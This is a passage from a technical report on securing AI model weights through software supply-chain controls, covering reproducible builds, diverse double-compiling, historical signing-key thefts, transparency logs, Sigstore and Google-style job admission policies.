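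Delaying new releases also delays security patches. A seven-day wait fits within the 21 days that RAND's SL2 allows for security updates, but it is a long time if attackers are already using the flaw. The sensible exception is to let urgent security fixes through early once a person has read the change, because an attacker can label a malicious release as a security fix.

Vetting outside packages is hard to sustain at scale. If the inference server uses 200 of them, each with one new version a month, and a reviewer needs two hours per version, the reviews take 400 hours a month, or the full working time of two or three people. Some reviewers would still miss subtle backdoors.

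Removing software therefore deserves more effort than it usually gets, because it leaves less for every other measure to cover. When the May attack reached Mistral's Python package, LiteLLM was unaffected because it called Mistral's service directly and had never installed the package. On the example cluster, a gateway such as LiteLLM only needs to pass prompts and answers along, so it can run on a machine outside the weight zone. A malicious release there could still steal customers' data and passwords but could not read the decrypted weights.

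PyTorch and the GPU driver will remain after this trimming. The organisation can build PyTorch on its own service from a pinned version of the source, so it no longer has to trust the project's release pipeline, though it still has to trust PyTorch's developers. For the closed parts of the driver, it can pin the hash and check NVIDIA's signature, but it has to trust NVIDIA about what they contain.

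## Rebuilding software independently to check what a signed binary contains

Signed provenance is only as reliable as the build service that writes it. An organisation can check the service by rebuilding the same source on separate machines and comparing the hashes. If the hashes match, either both builds are sound or someone has tampered with both in the same way. If they differ, the organisation holds the release until somebody explains the difference.

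Rebuilding can verify a signed binary only if an honest rebuild produces exactly the same file. The Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* page calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical output. A lot of software doesn't meet this standard, for harmless reasons.

### Why honest builds differ

| Cause | What happens | Fix |
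|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current date into the program or its manual | Give every build the same date, usually that of the last source change; many tools read it from a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
| File order | The disk lists files in no fixed order, and the build joins them in the order it receives them | Sort the list by name first |
| Build path | Debugging information records the folder, such as an engineer's home directory | Build in the same folder everywhere, or have the compiler replace the path |
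| Parallelism | Several tasks run at once and finish in a different order each time | Write the results in a fixed order, or run that step as a single task |
| Embedded signatures | The signature changes with each build, and other builders don't have the key | Compare files before signing, or remove the signatures first |
| Downloads during the build | A remote file changes between one build and the next | Store a copy and fix its hash |

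Engineers can find most of these faults with disorderfs, which shuffles what the file system returns to expose ordering faults early, and diffoscope, which locates the differences between two files.

Embedded signatures need the most care. Reproducible Builds (2026) relays a warning from the security researcher David A. Wheeler that naive ways of making the signing step produce the same signature every time can reveal the private key. The Linux kernel has a related problem because its builds often create a temporary key to sign modules (pieces of kernel code that load on demand), and two builds that do this never match. In March, Reproducible Builds (2026) reported a proposal for the kernel to check integrity by hash instead.

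An organisation should fix the harmless causes of mismatches, such as dates and folder names, before it lets a mismatch block a release. Somebody has to investigate each mismatch, and if nearly all of them are harmless, staff will start to approve them without investigating.

### Three builders, two of which must agree

Suppose the organisation builds the engineer's new inference server in three places. Builder A is its normal release service, builder B runs in another data centre under a different team, and builder C belongs to an outside security firm. Each builder signs the hash of the binary it produces. The 500 servers run a binary only if at least two builders have signed its hash.

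| Situation | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tampered | 4c81…e07a | 4c81…e07a | 4c81…e07a | The binary may run |
| An intruder controls A | 9d30…51bb | 4c81…e07a | 4c81…e07a | Servers refuse A's file and accept the other; investigators examine A |
| The build includes the current time | 17f2…c3d8 | a06b…42e1 | e59c…7b04 | No binary may run until an engineer fixes the build |
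| An intruder controls A and B | 9d30…51bb | 9d30…51bb | 4c81…e07a | The altered binary may run; only C's result gives a warning |

Because of the last case, a disagreement should raise an alarm even when two of the three builders agree. The organisation could instead require all three to agree, which would force an attacker to control all three, but an attacker who disabled one builder could then stop every release, including urgent security fixes.

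Each server should check the builders' signatures itself. If one central service collected the three hashes and approved the result, an intruder could take over that service and approve a binary whatever the builders found. Tools for this are still at an early stage. A developer announced on the Reproducible Builds mailing list version 0.1.0 of repro-threshold, which connects rebuilders' results to apt, Debian's package installer.

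To illustrate with invented figures how much protection the second and third builders add, suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance of taking over any one builder in a year, and that success against one doesn't help against another. The chance of controlling at least two of the three is then 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 percent. If all three builders start from the same base image, a stored copy of the operating system and build tools, and the attacker has a 1 percent chance of tampering with it, the total risk is about 1.1 percent. That is roughly nine times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared image.

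This kind of sharing is hard to avoid. Builders need the same compiler version to produce identical files, and the easiest way to get it is to download it from the same place. In 2015 many Chinese developers downloaded a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, from unofficial sites. It added malicious code to the apps they built, including a version of WeChat. A second build with that copy would have contained the same code.

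### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

A compiler is itself a compiled program, and its developers usually compile each new version with an older one. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the compiled version. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can still see this change.
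2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and put both changes into any new compiler it produces.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the result as the official compiler and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the infected compiler passes both changes on to every new compiler built with it. If builders A, B and C all used the infected compiler, their hashes would match and every copy of the login program would contain the password.

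Wheeler answered this with a test called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation. The test uses an unrelated compiler, here called T, to check whether a suspect compiler, C, matches its published source code:

1. Compile C's source code with C itself, and confirm that the result is identical to C.
2. Compile the same source code with T to get a new compiler, X. X contains different bytes from C because T produces different machine code, but X should behave as C's source code specifies.
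3. Compile C's source code again, this time with X, to get Y.
4. Compare Y with C.

If C is clean, C and X behave the same way. They must produce the same bytes from the same source code, so Y is identical to C. If C contains Thompson's changes, X doesn't, because T never added them. Y is then also clean, and it differs from C.

T doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, because it would defeat the test only if it contained a hidden change aimed at C's source code that led to the same infected result. Wheeler applied the test to GCC, the standard open-source C compiler on Linux, with Intel's compiler as T, and GCC passed. The test also correctly flagged a Lisp compiler that someone had deliberately rigged in Thompson's way. The test requires C's source code and a compiler that produces the same output every time. Passing it shows that C matches its source code, but the source code could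 still contain a backdoor.

Another defence is to start from a program so small that a person can check every byte. That seed builds a slightly more capable program, which builds another, until the chain reaches a modern compiler. In 2023 the Linux distribution GNU Guix announced that it could build more than 22,000 packages from a 357-byte seed. The process still needed a running kernel and a much larger prebuilt program to direct it, so users had to trust far more than 357 bytes of code.

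In its February report, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a more recent starting point called pnut. This C compiler by Laurent Huberdeau can build itself and another small compiler from readable source code and any standard Unix shell. Several independent shells exist, so an attacker would have to corrupt each one that a checker might use. For the example cluster, a reasonable compromise is to run Wheeler's test once for each new compiler version and give the resulting hash to all three builders.

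### How much real software can be rebuilt

Debian, a Linux distribution that many others build on, uses two tests to check whether its packages can be reproduced. The first is a stress test that builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. In a June 2026 copy of the results from Reproducible Builds, 36,485 packages in Debian's next release, or 95.4 percent, came out identical on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, while 3.3 percent did not. The second test rebuilds the packages Debian actually ships, using a record of the original build environment. Sibaud (2026) reported in May, in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*, a reproducibility rate of 98.29 percent for packages that work on any type of processor.

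The test on shipped packages is more useful for security, because a compromised build server can alter the packages that users receive while leaving test builds alone. Since May 9, 2026, Debian has used this test to keep new packages that can't be reproduced out of its next release. The release team said in a follow-up that it will allow some exceptions (Gevers, 2026, *Re*). An administrator can use debian-repro-status, a tool that Joost van Baal-Ilić announced on Debian's news feed, to check which of a server's packages Debian has reproduced.

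The compiler and tools for the Go programming language do even better, because anyone can exactly rebuild the official downloads from version 1.21, released in 2023, onward. The Go project also publishes the results of its own rebuilds. This helps the example cluster because Kubernetes, a common system for assigning jobs to servers, is written in Go.

Container images are far less likely to rebuild identically. For a study in the same February report, Oreofe Solarin tried to build images from 2,000 public code repositories that included instructions for doing so. Only 56 percent produced an image, and 2.7 percent of those images were identical when rebuilt. Changes to the build configuration raised the share of identical rebuilds to about 21 percent.

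Python packages matter most for machine learning. Brett Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, notes that PyPI has no defined way to perform reproducible builds. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, took 10,449 releases of popular packages written purely in Python and tried to rebuild them with two automated tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild:

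| | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that the tool could rebuild | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Rebuilt releases identical to the published file | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Identical files as a share of all 10,449 releases | 10.5% | 10.8% |

These low rates partly reflect the method. The tools have to work out how each publisher built a package, and macaron failed most often because it couldn't find the source repository. Many mismatches came from descriptive files inside the package, such as one that names the build tool. An organisation that builds its own copies on A, B and C controls the source and environment, and only needs its own builds to match.

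Some checkers ignore harmless differences between a rebuilt package and the published one. Google's OSS Rebuild, which rebuilds the most popular JavaScript, Python and Rust packages, normalises both versions before comparing them, according to a Google statement quoted in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Willison, 2025). Dietrich and White wrote a stricter tool that records each rule it applies. Where the source code matched, the tool classified 60.2 percent of macaron's rebuilds and 78.9 percent of OSS Rebuild's as equivalent to the published package. An attacker could try to hide code in whatever a checker ignores, so a looser comparison needs a short, public list of exceptions.

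Dietrich and White excluded another 1,731 releases because they contained compiled code, which neither tool can rebuild. The results therefore don't cover PyTorch, which contains a great deal of compiled code, or packages that depend on CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs.

Only NVIDIA can rebuild its closed firmware and libraries and much of its CUDA compiler, although it publishes source code for the kernel part of its Linux driver. Several builders can each compile PyTorch and link it with the same closed library, and their hashes will match even if that library is malicious. Wheeler's test isn't possible on the closed compiler either. Only NVIDIA could arrange an independent rebuild of these parts, for example by giving an outside auditor access to the source code.

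Rebuilding also gets harder over time. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app catalogue F-Droid had earlier reproduced exactly. According to the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), 83 percent still built, and 94 percent of those were identical to the originals. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. The organisation should therefore run all three builds at release time and keep every input for as long as the binary is in use.

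### What a rebuild would have found in SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Rebuilding SolarWinds' Orion from its clean source code would have exposed the backdoor, but only if the rebuild ran on machines the attackers couldn't reach. The attackers spent more than a year inside the company's network, so a second build server run by the same administrators might not have been enough. After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in parallel on separate systems and comparing the results.

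The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils is a harder case. An attacker using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. The attacker hid malicious code, disguised as test data, in the public repository. The script that activated it appeared only in the release archives, the packaged source files that Linux distributions usually build from. On affected systems, the backdoor let the holder of a particular private key run commands through the remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins used too much processor time.

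If three independent builders had all built XZ Utils from the release archive, they would have produced the same infected library and approved it. If one of them had built from the repository instead, its library would have been clean and its hash would not have matched the others. An organisation should therefore build from a specific version in the repository and generate any extra files itself.

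An archive can differ from its repository without an attack. Many projects add generated files to their archives, and Reproducible Builds (2024) reported that distributions agreed on the source code of version 5.9 of the zsh shell even though it didn't match the project's repository. Finding the right version to rebuild is also difficult. In one case Dietrich and White describe, macaron followed a package's signed provenance to the change that triggered the release. The version number was updated only in the next change, so macaron built version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2.

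Jia Tan could also have put the activating script in the repository. A reviewer might have noticed it there, but all three builders would have compiled the infected library and signed the same hash.

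## Protecting the keys that sign approved software

Independent builders can show that a binary matches its source code, but the 500 servers receive their results only as signatures. Anyone who can produce those signatures can approve software without building it. Suppose the example cluster relies on one release key, and an intruder who already controls an account on an inference server has copied it. He could sign his copying program on his own laptop, and then the admission check would accept it as a job and the kernel would let him start it directly. If the same key signs provenance, he could also forge a record that names the right repository and builder. The key server's check would still pass, because he hasn't altered the operating system that the machine measured at boot.

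An attacker can get a valid signature on malicious software by copying the private key, getting the owner's signing service to sign it, or getting a certificate authority to certify the attacker's own key under someone else's name. A server that checks only signatures can't detect any of these attacks.

### Copied keys at Bit9 and OpenAI

Bit9 sold allowlisting software to governments and large companies. A machine protected by it would "blindly trust and run anything signed by Bit9", according to Nextgov's *RSA-like sophisticated attack strikes another security contractor* (2013). Softpedia's *Bit9 Says Its Systems Had Been Compromised Since July 2012* reports that attackers broke in that July, probably through a flaw in the company's public website. Bit9 had not installed its own product on the systems they came in through. The virtual machine they reached was offline from late July until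 December, and Bit9 noticed the intrusion only in January 2013. By then the attackers had signed 32 files with a stolen certificate. KrebsOnSecurity (2013) gives the number as 33 and reports that malware signed this way went to three customers.

State attackers have used copied keys too. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware makers. In 2022 hackers leaked two of NVIDIA's signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them.

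OpenAI had to replace signing certificates twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes the first incident. On March 31, an automated job that signs the company's macOS apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. The Hacker News attributes that version to a North Korean group. The job had access to a certificate that covered four products, including the ChatGPT desktop app and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI concluded from the timing and order of the job's steps that the malware had probably not obtained the certificate, but treated the certificate as stolen anyway. The company blamed a misconfiguration in the job, which fetched a component by a movable label instead of a fixed hash and had no minimum age for new packages.

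The second replacement followed the TanStack attack in May. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the source code repositories that the malware reached held signing certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, and the attack also affected the company's Android keys. OpenAI re-signed all its apps. It had sped up work on package controls after the Axios incident, and those controls would have blocked the download, but the two employees' devices didn't have them yet.

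OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had misused the keys in either incident. Its evidence is strongest for macOS because Apple scans and records apps in a process called notarization, so OpenAI could check every entry made with its old certificates. Windows has no comparable record of every signed program. The keys were used to sign apps for customers' devices, and OpenAI did not explain in either notice how it signs software for the servers that hold its weights.

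### Adobe's signing service

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds a private key and signs whatever an authorised system sends it, without giving out the key. Adobe kept its signing keys in HSMs in physically secure rooms, but in September 2012 it disclosed that intruders had obtained valid Adobe signatures on malicious tools. The Next Web (2012) quotes Adobe's explanation that the intruders had taken over a build server and requested signatures "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software". Security Affairs' *Adobe Code Signing Certificate used to sign malware, who to blame?* reports that Adobe also confirmed nobody had extracted the key. The signing service had no way to distinguish the intruders' requests from those for a normal release.

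### DigiCert's missing certificates

On April 2, 2026, someone posing as a customer used the support chat of DigiCert, one of the world's largest certificate authorities, to send a malicious program disguised as a screenshot. Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* reports that security tools blocked it four times before a fifth attempt infected the support agent's computer. DigiCert contained that machine within a day but didn't discover a second infected machine until April 14, because protective software on the second machine was missing or not working.

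Support analysts could view DigiCert's customer portal as a customer would see it, and the attacker used this function to read initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. A code and an approved order were enough to collect the certificate, so DigiCert's checks on its customers did not stop the attacker. By the company's own account in The Hacker News, its threat model did not include a compromised analyst account that could see the codes.

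DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates by April 17. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*, 27 were tied to the attacker, and DigiCert revoked the other 33 as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them. Outsiders had reported 11 of the 27 after finding them on malware, and DigiCert's investigation found the other 16. The company said it was lucky that a researcher had spoken up. Its fixes include hiding the codes from analysts and restricting the files that people can send to support, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*.

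### Keeping keys in hardware, splitting them and shortening their lives

An HSM would have kept the key out of OpenAI's repositories and signing job, so a thief could not have copied it from either. Industry rules have required certified hardware for the keys behind public code-signing certificates since June 2023, according to DigiCert's *New private key storage requirement for standard code signing certificates*. Hardware doesn't help if an authority certifies a key that the attacker made, and it doesn't stop the misuse that Adobe suffered unless the signing service checks each request. On the example cluster, the service should sign a file only if the file matches both its provenance and an independent rebuild, and the service should get the rebuild's result directly from the second builder.

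Multi-party signing requires several people or machines to cooperate. A signing service can require two approvals before it uses the key, or the organisation can split the key into shares so that any two of three machines can jointly produce a signature without assembling the whole key. Fortanix's *Dual Control in Code Signing Using Crypto Interfaces* points out that the standard programming interfaces for cryptographic hardware don't cover this kind of dual control. Fortanix has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a product to fill that gap.

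Human approval is the weak part of multi-party signing. Someone who approves 20 releases a day will soon approve them by habit, and the LiteLLM attacker used stolen tokens to supply both approvals. Requiring two of three builders to sign the same hash, as described in the previous section, is a better form of multi-party signing because each signer has repeated the build. Human approval suits rare decisions, such as adding a new release key.

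Short-lived keys and certificates limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. The maximum lifetime of public code-signing certificates fell from 39 months to 459 days in February 2026 (DigiCert, *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates*), which still leaves a thief over a year. Microsoft's own signing service issues certificates that last only 72 hours, but short lifetimes do little against someone who can keep applying for new ones. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that obtained more than a thousand of these certificates, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities, and charged other criminals thousands of dollars to sign their malware, including fake Microsoft Teams installers that led to ransomware. Verifiers also normally accept a signature after its certificate expires if a trusted timestamp shows that the signer made it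 before then, because otherwise old software would stop working.

Using a separate signing key for each service limits how many services a stolen key disrupts. When OpenAI treated one certificate as stolen, it had to replace four products at once. Separate keys do less to protect the weights, because every server in the zone can read the whole weight file. A thief who has the key for the research tools needs only one of the 40 interpretability servers to read all the weights.

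### Transparency logs and Sigstore

A transparency log is a public or private list of signatures that makes misuse of a signing key visible. Whoever runs the log can add entries, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. The log hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The log then signs the root. To show that a binary's signature is in the log, the build system sends a server the entry and the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, and the server recalculates the root from them. With about a million entries (2²⁰), the path has only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root, which anyone who has saved an earlier root can detect.

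If the servers refuse any signature that isn't in the log, an intruder who has copied the release key has to log his signature before his program will run. The log doesn't stop him, so the organisation has to compare new entries with its own builds. Ideally, an automated monitor does this and raises an alarm within minutes, because copying the weights takes only 13 minutes.

A public log is hard to falsify because outsiders watch it, but they can also see what the organisation builds and how often. A private log keeps those details internal, but an intruder who controls the log server can show the weight servers one version and the monitor another. The usual defence is to have independent witnesses sign each root, and to have servers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. For a weight zone, a private log with witnesses run by another team and an outside firm seems the better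 choice.

Sigstore, an open-source project, combines a log with certificates so short-lived that developers have no lasting key to protect. A typical signature takes five steps:

1. The build platform gives the job a token that identifies its repository and release script.
2. The job creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to that identity.
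4. The job signs the binary, records the signature in Sigstore's log and discards the private key.
5. A server later checks the signature, the identity and the log entry, which also shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

This makes the token, rather than the key, the secret to protect. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the TanStack attacker used the stolen token to authenticate to Fulcio, and the malicious packages received signatures that nobody could distinguish from real ones. The Build L3 rule that keeps signing secrets away from build steps therefore has to cover the token too. On the example cluster, that means using a separate signing service that receives the finished file and never runs the code being built.

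### Trusting only the owner's keys, for named software

Windows and macOS have to run software from thousands of companies, so they accept certificates from outside authorities. A weight server doesn't need to, because it runs a short list of programs chosen by one organisation. *Subvert Trust Controls*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that Linux lacks the first-run signature check available on Windows and macOS. On a Linux server, the organisation can therefore decide from the start whose keys to trust.

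Public code-signing certificates are too easy for criminals to get. In *Reading the certificate leaves*, Walton (2026) linked a single Chinese crime group to 115 of them since 2024 and to 2,616 signed files. The certificates usually came from criminal resellers. Walton recommends either allowing only known good files or blocking known bad ones. Only the first is safe for a weight zone, because a block list contains only malware that somebody has already found.

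Relying on outside authorities also lets other companies' mistakes interrupt the service. In spring 2026 an update to Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, wrongly identified DigiCert's root certificates as malware and in some cases removed them. Hanspal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* that Microsoft confirmed and corrected the error.

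The example cluster's policy could look like this:

| Signing key | Software it may approve | Servers that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference release | The inference server and its settings | 400 inference servers |
| Fine-tuning release | The training program | 60 fine-tuning servers |
| Research release | Named interpretability tools | 40 interpretability servers |
| Imported software | GPU driver and operating system packages, listed by hash | All 500 |

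When a new driver arrives, the organisation checks NVIDIA's signature once, outside the zone, and then signs that exact version with its own key, so NVIDIA's key doesn't appear in the table. If somebody later steals NVIDIA's key, as happened in 2022, the weight servers won't run what the thief signs. The policy should also set a minimum version for each program, to keep out old releases with known flaws.

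People write broad allowlist rules because they are convenient. According to OpenAI's help page for businesses that allowlist its macOS apps, rules based on its Apple Team ID, which identifies the whole company, may need no change after the signing certificate is replaced, while rules based on the certificate's fingerprint need the new values that OpenAI lists. But a Team ID rule also matches anything a thief signs with the old certificate, until the Mac detects that Apple has revoked it.

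### A key found stolen after 30 days

Suppose the example cluster uses one release key for everything. The key has been in use for 180 days when the security team discovers that an intruder copied it 30 days ago. Bit9 took about six months to notice a similar theft. The organisation's build records list 120 binaries signed with the key, 90 before the theft and 30 after. Fourteen of them are in use, ten from before the theft and four from after. The transparency log holds 122 entries, so two signatures match no recorded build.

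After a signing key is stolen, the team's next steps depend on whether it can prove when each signature was made. A date written by the signer doesn't prove this, because the thief can set his own clock back. A trusted timestamp comes from a separate service that signs the hash of the signature together with the current time, so the thief can't get one dated before the theft.

| | With trusted timestamps and a log kept elsewhere | Without them |
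|---|---|---|
| Ten programs signed before the theft | Remain valid; a new signature can wait for a day or two | Nobody can prove their age, so engineers rebuild and re-sign them |
| Four programs signed since | Engineers compare them with independent rebuilds, then re-sign them | Engineers rebuild and re-sign them |
| The intruder's files | Two, with known hashes | An unknown number; the team searches every server |
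| Running jobs | Only jobs that started either of the two files stop | Every job stops or restarts from rebuilt software |

The kernel checks programs when they start, so revoking the key affects only later checks. Jobs running known good software can continue, but an intruder's program that is already running will also continue. The team has to find that program by its hash and take its server off the network, keeping the server's memory for investigators. Restarting all 400 inference servers, 20 at a time with 15 minutes for each group to reload the weights, would take five hours.

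The organisation must also re-sign older versions kept for emergency rollback, jobs scheduled to start later, and any provenance records and policy files that the key signed. Boot software needs a separate revocation list in the machine's firmware. Servers must also get the new public key from a trusted source. A root key should approve the list of release keys, because if the old release key could authorise its own replacement, the thief could use it to do the same. The organisation needs the root key only a few times a year, so it can stay offline in an HSM that several people must unlock together.

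The revocation date determines which existing signatures remain valid. Adobe revoked its certificate on October 4, 2012, but only for software signed after July 10, so its earlier releases were unaffected (US-CERT, *Adobe Releases Security Bulletin About Code Signing Certificate*, 2012). DigiCert set the date back to the day of issue, which invalidated every signature made with those certificates. That was right for certificates that attackers had held from the beginning. If the example cluster's access logs covered only the last 20 days, the team couldn't establish the date of the theft and would have to choose an earlier revocation date, perhaps the day the key was created, which would invalidate all 120 signatures.

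An abrupt revocation can stop legitimate work. OpenAI waited about four weeks after each announcement before revoking the old certificate, because Apple had agreed to block new notarizations with it and fake apps would fail the default check in the meantime. Some users were still unprepared. One complained on Apple's developer forum, in a post titled *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, that Codex had ended up in the trash, and an Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios.

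The example cluster's team can't wait four weeks while the weights are at risk, but it can use the same approach. As soon as the team has checked the 14 programs, it replaces the rule "accept anything signed by this key" with a list of their hashes. The thief's signatures then stop working at the next check, and the engineers can re-sign everything else without an outage.

The team should test the revocation by trying to start a harmless file signed with the old key on each type of server. According to a reader's comment under SANS Internet Storm Center's *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, Adobe found that moving its certificate to Windows's list of untrusted certificates did not stop the malicious tools from running. Investigators must also review 30 days of outgoing traffic from every server where the two unexplained files ran, because a new key does not protect weights that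 have already been copied out.

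## Checking each job before it starts and giving it the right to read weights

A signature protects the weights only if the cluster refuses jobs that lack one. The controller, the program that receives job requests and assigns them to servers, usually makes this check. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes such a check on Borg, the company's internal system for running jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Google built it to stop an employee acting alone, or an intruder using one employee's account, from reaching user data. The weights in the example cluster face the same risk.

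### Tying permission to reviewed code

Every Borg job runs under a service identity, Google's version of a workload identity. Databases and other services grant these identities access. When Borg starts a job, it gives the job a certificate for ALTS, the system that Google's programs use to authenticate each other. Only the employees responsible for a service can start jobs under its identity.

Without a further check, those employees could run any program under the identity, so trusting the identity would mean trusting all of them. Google therefore attaches a policy to each identity specifying the code and settings that may run under it. When Google announced the system publicly in 2019, it called this a move from a job identity to a code identity.

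On the example cluster, the same design would take five steps:

1. The key server's access list names an identity, `inference-prod`, and no people.
2. An engineer asks the controller to run a program as `inference-prod`.
3. The controller compares the program and its settings with the policy for `inference-prod`.
4. If they comply, the controller issues a certificate for `inference-prod` and starts the job.
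5. The job presents the certificate to the key server when it asks for the decryption key.

If the engineer submits her copying script, the process ends at step 3, so the script never receives the certificate even though she has permission to run jobs as `inference-prod`. The key server doesn't have to examine build records, because only software that passed the policy check can hold the identity.

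One loosely checked job can undo this protection. If the interpretability researchers also ran their experiments as `inference-prod`, anyone who could submit an experiment could use it to read the weights. Inference, fine-tuning and research therefore need separate identities, each with its own policy.

### Google's requirements, daily recheck and emergency bypass

By default, Google's policies set three requirements:

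- The code must be auditable. Signed provenance has to lead from the container image back to readable source code, which Google keeps even if nobody submitted it to the main repository.
- The code must be submitted. The build has to start from a specified place in the repository, which generally means that a second engineer reviewed the code.
- The configuration must be submitted, so settings get the same review as code.

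Every Borg service must have a policy, and changing a policy is a code change that needs review. Services without sensitive data can have looser policies, and Google sometimes approves exceptions for others, including turning the check off. For some machine-learning development, Google uses other controls instead of advance review, which matters for researchers working near model weights.

Borg Prime, the central controller, checks the policy before granting the certificate. Another process then checks running jobs at least once a day, because a policy may change after a job starts. If a job no longer complies, the process notifies the service's owners but doesn't stop the job. Rechecking also requires good records. In the chapter *Deploying Code*, Google engineers Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues say they had to combine three sets of logs to reconstruct what each job had requested.

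In an emergency, a developer can override the check with a flag and a written justification. The system logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of its code, and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the identity. Developers can also use the flag if the checking system fails and would otherwise block a deployment.

*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, November 2025) reports that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week, or about 6,600 a second. The article says that Google first introduced the check with policies that only recorded violations, but found that its staff then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically enforces the policy from the start, after a brief trial to confirm that the rules are right. The article uses the name Binary Authorization for both the internal system and the product that Google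 sells, so some of its details may not apply to Borg.

These are Google's own accounts, and neither reports how many services have exceptions or how often developers use the bypass. They are good evidence that a company can run this kind of check at a very large scale, but weaker evidence that the check would stop a skilled attacker.

### Why a changed setting can be as dangerous as changed code

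The binary that the build system signed is only part of a job. The request to run it also includes command-line flags, environment variables, folders to attach from the server's disk, and sometimes helper programs to run beside it. Any of these can expose the weights without changing the signed file. For example, crash reports can contain the decrypted weights, and an environment variable can make Linux load an extra library into a program as it starts.

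Organisations often review settings less strictly than code. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never build a production program from locally modified code might deploy a changed setting without saving it in version control or asking for a review. They recommend checking settings into a repository and reviewing and testing them like any other change. The controller can then compare each request with the reviewed file.

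The comparison has to cover the final version of the request. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes security fundamentals part 5*, Kubernetes first applies the admission controllers that modify a request, one after another. If one of them adds a flag or a helper program, an earlier comparison would miss it. The admission check also can't cover settings that a program downloads after it starts, so a program that handles weights should accept only harmless settings this way.

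### Four requests to the inference service

A policy for the example cluster could look like this, with invented values:

```
POLICY for identity inference-prod

ALLOW, with a certificate valid for 24 hours, if:
    the submitter belongs to the inference operations team
    the job will run on one of the 400 inference servers
    the request names the binary by its hash
    the inference release key has signed that hash
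    the provenance gives builder    = release-builder
                         repository = serving/inference
                         branch     = release
    the version is 41 or later
    every setting matches the reviewed settings file
    the request contains no setting that the file omits

ALLOW FOR 2 HOURS on at most 20 servers, and alert the security team, if:
    the request has the emergency flag and a written reason
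    two people other than the submitter approve it with security keys
    the provenance gives builder    = release-builder
                         repository = serving/inference
    the settings pass the same two tests as above

REFUSE everything else, and report which line failed
```

Suppose that the controller receives four requests:

| Request | Binary | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
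| An engineer deploys the new inference server | 4c81…e07a, signed | Match the reviewed file | The job starts and receives its certificate |
| The same engineer submits her copying script | 72ad…90c5, unsigned | Match the reviewed file | The controller refuses it because it has no signature |
| Someone deploys the approved server with a different flag | 4c81…e07a, signed | Crash reports on; the reviewed file has them off | The controller refuses it because a setting differs |
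| The service is failing and an engineer submits an urgent fix | e8b1…33d0, from an unreviewed branch | Match the reviewed file | The job starts on 20 servers for two hours and the security team receives an alert |

A check of the binary alone would have accepted the request with the changed flag, since the binary's hash, signature and provenance are all correct. The refusal message should also include what the submitter needs to fix, such as turning off crash reports. Spradlin and colleagues abandoned an early, very flexible policy language because it couldn't produce useful error messages.

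The emergency rule is the weakest part of the policy. Two hours is long enough to copy the weights about nine times, so an alert that someone reads the next morning is too late. The example policy is therefore stricter than Google's published procedure, which requires a justification and sends alerts but doesn't mention a second approver. The two approvers should read the change itself, and the release builder should still produce the binary, so that nobody can use the bypass to run a file from a laptop. The organisation also has to decide in advance how the kernel check on those 20 servers will accept the emergency build.

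Many emergencies don't need a bypass. If the new version is crashing, the team can go back to an older version that still meets the policy's minimum. The organisation should keep a few such versions ready and practise the switch. Spradlin and colleagues also want bypasses to be rare because investigators can't pick out an attacker's bypass among dozens of routine ones.

The 24-hour certificate improves on a daily recheck that only sends notifications. A job has to renew the certificate to keep its identity, and the controller can apply the current policy at each renewal. If it does, a job that no longer complies loses access to the key server within a day. It would still have any weights it had already loaded, so the security team would have to stop the job.

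### Equivalents outside Google

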